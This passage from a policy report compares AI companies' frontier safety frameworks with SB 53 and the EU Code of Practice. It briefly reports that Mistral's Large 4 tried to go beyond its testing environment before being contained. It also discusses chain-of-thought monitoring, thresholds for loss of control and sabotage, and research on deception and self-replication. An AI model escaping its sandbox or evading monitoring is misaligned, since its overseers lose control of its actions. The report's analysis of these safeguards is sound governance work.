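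Meta's whistleblowing provisions also closely match SB 53. Employees will be able to report anonymously and receive regular updates, as the law requires, and Meta uses the statute's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta also promises to explain its redactions, justify changes to the framework and publish a report with each new frontier model, all of which SB 53 requires of large frontier developers.

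Some of the wording resembles the Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Like the Code's signatories, Meta will reassess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". Meta will also publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave, which the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office. But Meta did not adopt the whole Code. Its framework does not treat harmful manipulation as a catastrophic risk or estimate when Meta's models will reach higher risk levels.

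Given these similarities, Meta very likely wrote the revision with both laws in mind, but the laws may not have caused every change. Neither law required Meta to replace "Stop", for example, and the new hacking tests go well beyond what SB 53 requires a developer to describe.

If SB 53 covered Meta from 1 January, the company needed a framework on all ten of the law's subjects from that day, but its change log lists no revision between February 2025 and April 2026. Meta may have published a separate compliance framework, or it may not have considered itself covered until Muse Spark.

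### Microsoft's revision for the new laws

Microsoft was much clearer about its reasons. The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the February revision as a one-year update following the completion of the Code of Practice, the RAISE Act and SB 53. The revision tightened some of the commitments in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and relaxed others.

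| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those above 10^26 operations or likely to have frontier capabilities | Those that the new laws cover, and some fine-tuned models |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Repeat of in-depth tests | At least every six months | When the risk changes materially |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days if material |
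| Loss of control and manipulation | Not tracked | Tracked, but without thresholds |
| Response to a risk it cannot mitigate | Pause development and deployment | The same |

Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly framework reviews is the clearest case of a company lowering a voluntary commitment to the legal minimum. Microsoft wrote that it changed the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a yearly review, but it allowed Microsoft to keep reviewing the framework every six months. Microsoft attributed its less frequent in-depth tests to emerging industry standards, not to regulation.

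The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations brings in models trained with a tenth of the computing power that triggered screening in 2025. But the new version drops Microsoft's promise to screen any model, whatever its size, that it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. A small but unusually capable model could now go unscreened if no law covers it.

Microsoft screens any model, including another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This follows the European Commission's guidelines and probably goes further than SB 53.

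Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities. For weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, it describes what a model could do at each of four levels of risk. For the two new capabilities, it wrote only that it is researching how to evaluate them and what level of risk to accept. If SB 53 covers Microsoft, this may not meet the law's requirement on thresholds, although the company could argue that its levels for autonomy partly do.

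Other additions are more substantial. Microsoft now explains how it models each risk, names the standards it follows and commits to investigating serious incidents. It also specifies that experts independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in outside evaluators. However, the 2026 version no longer mentions one safeguard from the 2025 version, automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

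### Amazon's existing framework

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the Seoul commitments but no statute. It sets one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the full automation of AI research. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not release it to the public without adequate safeguards.

Amazon had applied this framework before California's governor signed SB 53. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, twelve weeks before the signing, reports an evaluation of the company's most capable model at the time. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies report on their AI practices, Amazon also said it used its own framework to classify the risks of its Nova models.

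Amazon's framework already covers much of what SB 53 requires, so the company would need to add fairly little if the law applies to it. Amazon explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside experts, responds to incidents and protects model weights. Nearly three of the document's eight pages describe security. Senior leaders must review the safeguards before a release, and the company promises to revisit the document at least once a year.

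European law might require more. Amazon signed the Code of Practice, but its public framework has no threshold for two of the Code's four risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Any fuller version written for the AI Office could remain unpublished.

### NVIDIA's different definition of a frontier model

NVIDIA's latest known framework predates the signing of all three state laws. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which they defined as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. Most leading developers could say the same for much of the year under that definition. The statement does not settle whether SB 53 covers NVIDIA, because the law counts training operations. Simkin and colleagues consider that count a poorer measure of risk than a model's abilities,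 use and autonomy.

NVIDIA gives each danger a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying three factors:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A problem scores higher the more often it occurs, the longer it lasts and the harder it is to notice. NVIDIA then adds safeguards and recalculates the score. In its example, three safeguards reduce the risk score for a model spreading disinformation from 49 to 5. However, the values NVIDIA allows for each factor can't produce a score of 49; the closest possible score is 48.

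The framework's more serious flaw is that it does not specify a score above which NVIDIA would refuse to release a model. NVIDIA's riskiest models need approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, but the framework does not limit how much risk the committee can accept. If SB 53 covered NVIDIA, the company would probably have to add capability thresholds to the framework.

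### Risks from internal use

Internal use is a good place to look for the law's influence, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover it and these companies' voluntary frameworks had largely left it out.

Of the four companies, only Meta is known to have added a commitment to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give "relevant authorities" a summary where appropriate. The commitment is new in its April framework. SB 53 requires such summaries, as *At the Frontier*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains. A company worried about internal use might well assess the risk voluntarily, but it would have less reason to promise the government a summary. That promise is the strongest evidence that SB 53 added something to Meta's framework.

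Microsoft named SB 53 as one of the reasons for revising its framework, but did not add a passage on internal use. It tests models during training and protects their weights, which should reduce some of the danger. But its final review concerns deployment, and Microsoft does not explain whether its own staff can use a model extensively before that review. If Microsoft is a large frontier developer, its February framework seems to omit a subject the law requires, though it had no duty to cover that subject if it has not trained a model above 10^26 operations.

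Amazon's framework has the same gap, since its main commitment applies to public release. NVIDIA restricts access to the weights of a model that shows frontier capabilities, but its assessment process has no separate step for internal use. Both companies wrote these texts before SB 53 became law.

Early adopters have not fully solved the problem either. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company.

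## What has the law obtained from developers that had published nothing?

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, five months after California's duty began. It had found no published framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and it advised all four to publish a full one.

Z.ai confirmed in the institute's survey that it had not published a framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the finding that they had not published one depends on the institute's search of public documents. That search wasn't perfect, since the institute listed xAI's August 2025 framework as the company's latest although xAI had issued a new version in December.

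A company that has not published a framework has not necessarily broken the law. The US state laws probably don't cover most of these developers, and the EU allows a company to give its framework to the regulator without publishing it.

### Four explanations for a missing framework

The American duty to publish a framework applies only to developers above two thresholds, one for the computing power used to train their models and one for revenue. A developer that has published nothing may be below one or both. If it is above both, it may be out of the authorities' practical reach or ignoring the law.

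| Developer | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably below both thresholds | Probably owes the AI Office a framework for its newest model |
| Alibaba | Known models are below the compute threshold; revenue is far above the limit | Newer models may be covered |
| DeepSeek | V3 is far below the compute threshold; revenue is unknown | Newer models may be covered |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 is below the compute threshold, and revenue is too low | Newer models may be covered |
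| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 is below the compute threshold; revenue is unknown | Newer models may be covered |
| MiniMax | Training compute is unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Training compute is unknown; revenue is far above the limit | Unknown |

Chinese developers' training figures, where public, support the compute explanation, and Z.ai's low revenue also exempts it. But these figures describe models that the companies have since replaced. By October 2026, Mistral was comparing its new model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Training any of these could have taken far more computing power than training its predecessors.

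There is no good evidence that any of these companies is ignoring a state law. An investigator would first have to show that one of them had trained a model above the compute threshold, and the companies hold most of the records that could prove it.

### Mistral's duties in Europe

Mistral is the easiest of these companies for the EU to supervise. It has its headquarters in Paris and signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice. It released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

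Mistral disclosed that it trained the model on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. That is enough for a rough estimate of how long it would have needed to cross each compute threshold. If every chip sustained about 10^15 operations per second, a plausible rate for training with 16-bit numbers, the cluster would perform about 3.3 × 10^23 operations a day:

- 10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^23) ≈ 30 days, for the EU
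- 10^26 ÷ (3.3 × 10^23) ≈ 300 days, for the three states

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both periods. Mistral had gone about five months without a major release, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, so a training run of more than a month is easy to believe, but one of ten months is much less likely.

The model is therefore probably above the European threshold for presuming systemic risk. But news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian report on the release, found that Mistral's documents do not show how the model is classified. Releasing the weights would not exempt Mistral, because the AI Act's exemptions for openly licensed models do not cover those with systemic risk.

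If the model is covered, Mistral can meet its main duties under the Code without publishing anything. It notifies the Commission, gives the AI Office its framework and sends the office a report on the model by the time of release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares these reports to system cards. Mistral would have to publish a summary of either document only if the risks made that necessary.

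Mistral has not publicly confirmed sending the AI Office a framework, and there is no evidence that it did not send one. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reported that Mistral told the news agency AFP in July that it complies with the AI Act. That could mean it has a confidential framework, or that it believed none of its models at the time required one.

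The classification should eventually become public, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the list won't include what Mistral promised to do about those risks.

### What the AI Office can learn from a confidential framework

A confidential framework can still constrain a company if the AI Office reads it closely and uses its enforcement powers. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) doubts that access to companies' documents and models is enough. She argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the office has to enforce rules whose key terms the companies partly define for themselves. Each company decides what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. It does not have to disclose these as choices, so the office may struggle to compare companies. She proposes a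 public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

The Commission was also still clarifying what frameworks should contain. On 28 October 2026, it published a report titled *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A framework must describe how the company allocates four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. The report includes a checklist because this measure needed the most clarification.

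The Future of Life Institute had asked Mistral to publish this sort of information, along with its framework. If Mistral has followed the Code, it has already written down who holds each role. Publishing that part would take very little work and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### What Mistral has disclosed about severe risks

In its public statements, Mistral focuses on cyberattacks and treats its model's hacking ability mainly as a selling point. It reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, the hacking test on which Grok 4.20 had scored 53% in April. It also claimed that the model ranked among the top five worldwide on an independent cybersecurity index.

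Mistral argues that defenders need these abilities. To fix a flaw, they often must first prove that an attacker could exploit it, and several leading closed models refuse to help with that. Strict safeguards do hinder this work, but the same ability also helps attackers. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards.

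Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation to test. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. According to Cybernews, he said the company had expected this and contained it.

These are sensible precautions, but on 6 October, while testing was still under way, Mistral had already promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October. The tests could have led Mistral to change its plans, but outsiders don't know what results would have made it do so. A published framework with risk acceptance criteria would have included this information in advance. That matters more for open weights than for a model behind a company's own service, because Mistral cannot recall downloaded copies.

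Mistral's leaders have been dismissive of other severe risks. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called American AI companies' warnings of an existential threat self-serving. He takes hacking more seriously, and told a French parliamentary inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks and suggest exploits, as reported in The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*. He also claimed that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of that ability, so if Mensch is right, Mistral has a strong reason to explain its own release decisions.

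### Mistral's objection to the index

Mistral told AFP that the Future of Life Institute's method suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones. Mistral argued that companies that download a model decide how to configure and deploy it, and can build the safety controls they need.

The argument has some force. A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers controls who can use it and can monitor every request, whereas Mistral may not know the bank has it. Mistral has also published a tool for such customers. Shieldstral lets a developer write a safety policy as a question and answers yes or no for each piece of content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

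But someone planning an attack would not install such a tool. Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, the highest rate among open models. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says Mistral also warned that the safeguards on its service do not carry over when someone hosts the model elsewhere. The decision to release the weights is Mistral's last chance to control the risk, so it is a natural subject for a framework.

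Other developers have shown that they can assess open-weight models for severe risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. AFP also noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all ranked above Mistral despite releasing many open-weight models.

### Enforcing the rules against Chinese developers

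The state laws and the AI Act apply to foreign companies, but to enforce them a regulator must be able to obtain evidence and impose a penalty. In a California lawsuit against DeepSeek, the attorney general would have to prove that the company had used more than 10^26 operations, though its training records and staff are in China. Even if he won, he might find few assets in the United States from which to collect a penalty.

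Alibaba sells cloud services and consumer goods abroad, and ByteDance built TikTok into a global business, so both have a lot to lose from a dispute with a Western regulator. DeepSeek, by contrast, gives away its weights and depends much less on foreign offices or sales.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The case did not involve safety frameworks, but a company that takes this position on privacy law could easily take it on the AI Act.

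The Commission has more power over a foreign developer than California does, because it can test a model without the developer's records and restrict the model's availability in Europe. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* explains that the law also covers models supplied free of charge, so a developer cannot avoid it by giving away the weights. It adds that companies that have not signed the Code should expect closer checks. A ban would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

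The AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This delay covers DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's first Kimi K2, however much computing power they used, but not newer models.

Open weights also let a government study a model without the developer's help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using its own tests and Z.ai's published results. Such an assessment can show what a model does, but not how the developer decides whether to release the next one.

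### What Chinese rules and pledges require

In China, officials and standards bodies set out much of what an American company would put in its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese rules on safety frameworks lists no binding national requirement to publish one. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessments of high-risk systems, but their rules do not directly apply to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

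| Document | Status | Relevance to severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Policy guidance, September 2025 | Abuse of open-source models; loss of control |
| Risk Management Standard | Voluntary national standard | Weapons-related misuse; loss of control |
| Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services | National standard, in effect since November 2025 | General safety of AI services |
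| AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge, December 2024 | Abuse of AI in frontier fields |

The guidance shows that Chinese experts worry about many of the same dangers as Western experts. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) attribute it to China's most influential AI standards body and find growing concern about loss of control. The newest of the national standards, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers generative AI services, so it focuses on products rather than on a developer's plans for its most dangerous future models.

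The company pledge, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai signed, comes closest to the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to run regular security tests that simulate attacks, and to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. A state research institute under China's industry ministry published the pledge, so signing it may carry more weight in China than a private promise would.

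None of this gives outsiders the information SB 53 requires from a large frontier developer. The public cannot see how dangerous a model would have to be for Alibaba to withhold it, or check whether the company followed its own rule. The institute's reviewers said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment, not leadership by the companies. They said that relying entirely on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity."

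### What the Chinese developers do and disclose

Z.ai gave the fullest account of its practices because it was the only non-publisher in the index to answer the survey. It reported a safety team of at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. It also said it can return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this and held an emergency drill in the past year.

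One of Z.ai's survey answers suggests that it may have an internal framework. The company reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defined as the level at which a company's own safety framework would bar release. To apply the policy, Z.ai must have decided what level of risk is unacceptable, or at least who would decide.

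Z.ai also said it has an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable, but it has not published the plan because the field is developing rapidly and "there are still many uncertainties" about the solutions. Every developer faces these uncertainties, which are a better reason to revise a document often than to keep it secret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from February, describes experiments on deception, self-replication, and agents that change as they expand their own memory and tools. Researchers can evidently publish useful work on these dangers before they have settled how to manage them.

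Z.ai's testing had an important gap for a company that releases open weights. It had fine-tuned a model to see how dangerous the model could become, but only for deception and autonomy. It did not report doing so for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the areas OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. The institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful preparation for incidents, but nobody has independently verified the company's answers.

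Alibaba disclosed less about its procedures, but the institute found it more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. A team working on its Qwen models and the company's wider security team both deal with safety. The institute gave DeepSeek no comparable credit. Developers without a framework therefore differ considerably in how much safety work they do.

### When another company uses the model

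Many people use other companies' services to access models from developers that had published no safety framework. Z.ai released GLM-5 under a permissive licence, and it is available through OpenRouter, an American service that connects customers to many models, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Mistral has offered its customers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 since August 2026.

In most such cases, California does not require any company to publish a framework for the model. If an American start-up fine-tunes GLM-5 with a little computing power and sells the result, neither the start-up nor Z.ai has to publish one.

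If Alibaba released the weights of a much larger model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, Alibaba would need a framework but the start-up still would not. The start-up's customers would depend on the promises of a company in China, even though the start-up could have removed the model's safeguards.

Hosting an unmodified model doesn't create the safety framework duty in California either. A host can choose to apply its own framework to other companies' models. But Microsoft promises to screen them only after heavy fine-tuning, and most hosting involves no training.

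In the EU, a company can modify a model using up to a third of the original training compute without taking on the provider's duties. For GLM-5, that is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than most businesses would use to adapt a model. A company that passed this limit would need a safety framework only if the modified model posed systemic risk.

If GLM-5.3 is above the European threshold, the duty to have a framework falls on its developer, Z.ai, and not on Mistral for offering it. But Mistral's offering it could make enforcement easier, because the Commission can restrict the model's availability in Europe. Z.ai might ignore such an order, whereas Mistral, a French company with its own European data centres, could not easily do so.

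### First frameworks since January 2026

No developer is confirmed to have published its first framework of any kind after 1 January 2026. The known compliance frameworks from this year came from companies that already had a framework. For example, OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its original policy.

This evidence does not rule out a first framework from a company that has received less attention. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers up to June, not including Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. METR's list of six Seoul signatories without a framework dates from December 2025, before California's duty began. A newly large American developer could also have published a framework without appearing in either source.

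Inflection AI, the only American company on METR's list, is an unlikely candidate. Its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024, and it has probably not trained a model above 10^26 operations. A smaller company that wanted to publish voluntarily could start from METR's sample framework for developers behind the frontier, or from its sample modelled on the EU's requirements.

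## How do the late adopters' documents compare with those of the early adopters?

The comparison depends on which of the early adopters' documents is used, because Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary framework and a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy commits the company to more than xAI or Meta has promised, especially on outside review. Meta's framework compares much better with OpenAI's compliance framework, and is more specific than it in places. xAI's current framework is weaker than both of these, mainly because it contains so little detail.

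The choice of document matters because SB 53 makes only the compliance framework binding. A developer can usually abandon a promise in a separate voluntary document without penalty, as long as it does not mislead the public about what it is doing.

The gap between early and late adopters is smaller when their compliance frameworks are compared with each other than when the late adopters' frameworks are compared with the early adopters' voluntary ones. The comparison with voluntary frameworks shows how much more the early adopters say they will do, while the comparison between compliance frameworks shows how much more they have to do.

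### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

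Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework uses tiers to evaluate how dangerous a model's abilities are and explains the company's approach to safeguards, model weights and incidents.

This list of risks is longer in some respects than the one in the voluntary policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for four abilities:

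- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the few specialists who could design new weapons of these kinds
- carrying out sabotage from a position of trust, for example inside an AI company
- automating research in sensitive fields, above all AI research

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users or for nuclear and radiological weapons. It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean larger disasters than California's SB 53 does, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses SB 53's definition only in its compliance documents. An attack that killed 100 people could meet that definition but fall far short of the policy's.

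The compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy on what happens after a model reaches a tier. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" because it attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. She argues that Anthropic has put its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy, which the law cannot enforce, and left the enforceable framework vague.

Her criticism was strongest when the compliance framework first appeared. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required specific safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it could not introduce them immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It replaced that version on 24 February 2026, 67 days after publishing the compliance framework, and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet the required standards.

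Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy therefore includes measures that Anthropic has not promised to take. The plans and recommendations differ greatly for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

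Using the older policy for legal compliance might not have preserved it. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it justifies the change, and Anthropic (2026) published its reasons for the rewrite. But until Anthropic changed the policy, the state could have sought a penalty for any failure to follow it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI describes the document as both its framework under California law and the public summary of the one it prepared under the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

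The compliance framework covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend largely on training compute. The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, so OpenAI could apply its voluntary safeguards to an unusually capable small model that the compliance framework does not cover.

The compliance framework has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, they work as follows:

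- **Tier 1:** The model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help.
- **Tier 2:** The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- **Tier 3:** The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of engineering or producing a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

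OpenAI takes some sensible precautions in applying these tiers. It treats a model's test results as a minimum estimate of its abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The addition is slight, since OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, describes its approach as "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also warns that most of its tiers for loss of control may change substantially.

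The document does not set a fixed response to each tier. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not define those levels or specify the safeguards that a Tier 2 or Tier 3 model needs. According to a summary by the software company Future AGI, the Preparedness Framework links safeguards to capability levels more clearly, requiring sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability.

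The earlier beta version of the Preparedness Framework was stricter still. As OpenAI (2025) described it in an update for the Paris summit, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, so it would have had to stop if the risk remained critical. The compliance framework contains no equivalent rule.

OpenAI's description of severe harm also differs from SB 53's. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. This probably does not create a gap in coverage, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

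### Google DeepMind's practice

It is unclear whether Google also has a separate compliance framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with updating its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Future AGI dates the latest revision to April 2026 and reports that it added lower capability levels intended to give earlier warning of danger.

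Google DeepMind appears to be ahead of the others on manipulation, since Future AGI lists it among the risks for which DeepMind has set critical capability levels. OpenAI's compliance framework has no such level for manipulation, and neither Meta nor xAI has published one.

If Google uses the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, its more detailed commitments are enforceable in California, and Google would be more exposed to penalties than a company that makes its best promises only in a voluntary document.

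### xAI and Meta beside Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the latest frameworks from xAI and Meta with OpenAI's compliance framework and Anthropic's voluntary policy. xAI's June framework may not have replaced its December one in California, so the table marks where the December framework covers something the June one omits.

| | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | OpenAI, compliance framework, May 2026 | Anthropic, voluntary policy, July 2026 |
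|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Numerical criteria | None; two limits in December | Scores on named tests, some only as examples | None published for test results | Twice the normal pace of AI progress |
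| When a model crosses a criterion | Proceeds only if xAI finds the risk acceptable | Continues with safeguards that reduce the risk | Not deployed until the risk is acceptable | Planned protections, plus a published weighing of risks and benefits |
| Internal use | Proceeds only if xAI finds the risk acceptable | Regular assessments, with a summary for authorities as appropriate | Covered "in some cases" | Public reports on the riskiest internal models |
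| Outside review | No section on it | Experts consulted where appropriate | Optional | Yearly check of procedures; review of some risk reports |
| Who decides | Staff assigned to each risk in December | Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Mostly left to the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Listing more risks does not make a framework more protective. xAI's framework lists manipulation without explaining how the company addresses it, whereas Meta's omits manipulation but is much more specific about the risks it covers.

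Meta also publishes the most useful numbers. OpenAI compares its models' test results with thresholds it sets in advance, but it does not publish those thresholds in its compliance framework. An outsider with a model's test scores could check some of Meta's decisions, such as whether to run harder hacking tests, but could not check OpenAI's.

Anthropic's main number is harder to apply. One sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research is progress at double the normal rate, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one year. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold a year. Effective computing power would then normally grow 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. To meet the definition, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research caused much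 of the increase, which is a matter of judgement.

Each of the four companies assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and judges whether it is low enough, rather than making the decision automatic. They explain this judgement to different degrees. Anthropic promises to publish its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. For each frontier model it deploys, Meta will publish its reasons in what it calls a preparedness report.

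If Meta keeps its promises, its reports should be unusually informative. They would describe the time and resources Meta spent on testing, the results of comparable models, and any training methods that might have made a model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's compliance framework specifies less about what its reports will contain. Meta can, however, first offer a model to a limited percentage of users and describe those trials only when it publishes the report on the wider release. It will do a preliminary assessment before a trial if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area.

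### Internal use, outside review and the final decision

Anthropic's voluntary policy is the strongest of the four on internal use. Every three to six months, the company will publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. The report will always cover internal models that carry out large-scale research autonomously. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

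OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal models only "in some cases" and only for the risk that they will evade oversight. SB 53 requires a developer to address catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly. For example, an employee could use an unreleased model to help make a weapon without the model evading oversight. OpenAI may cover such cases through its security measures, which include screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity, but the framework's stated scope omits these cases.

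The companies' commitments on outside review show the difference between a choice and a duty:

- OpenAI: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts"
- Meta: "where appropriate, external experts"
- Anthropic: "we will commission a third-party review"

xAI's June framework has no equivalent sentence. Anthropic's promised review will take place about once a year and will cover whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

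Anthropic has a separate process for outside review of its Risk Reports. Review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy, has no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish disagreements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

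These commitments are much firmer than those of the other three, but nobody can enforce them under SB 53 unless Anthropic has also included them in its compliance framework. Anthropic presents the reviews of its reports as an experiment, since no established organisations do this work.

Executives make the final decision at Anthropic and Meta. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Meta's document is less consistent, since one passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

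OpenAI's compliance framework mentions recommendations from the company's Safety Advisory Group but leaves the details of who approves a deployment to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI ignored that appendix, it could argue that it had not broken the compliance framework, which SB 53 makes binding. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

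### How Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks

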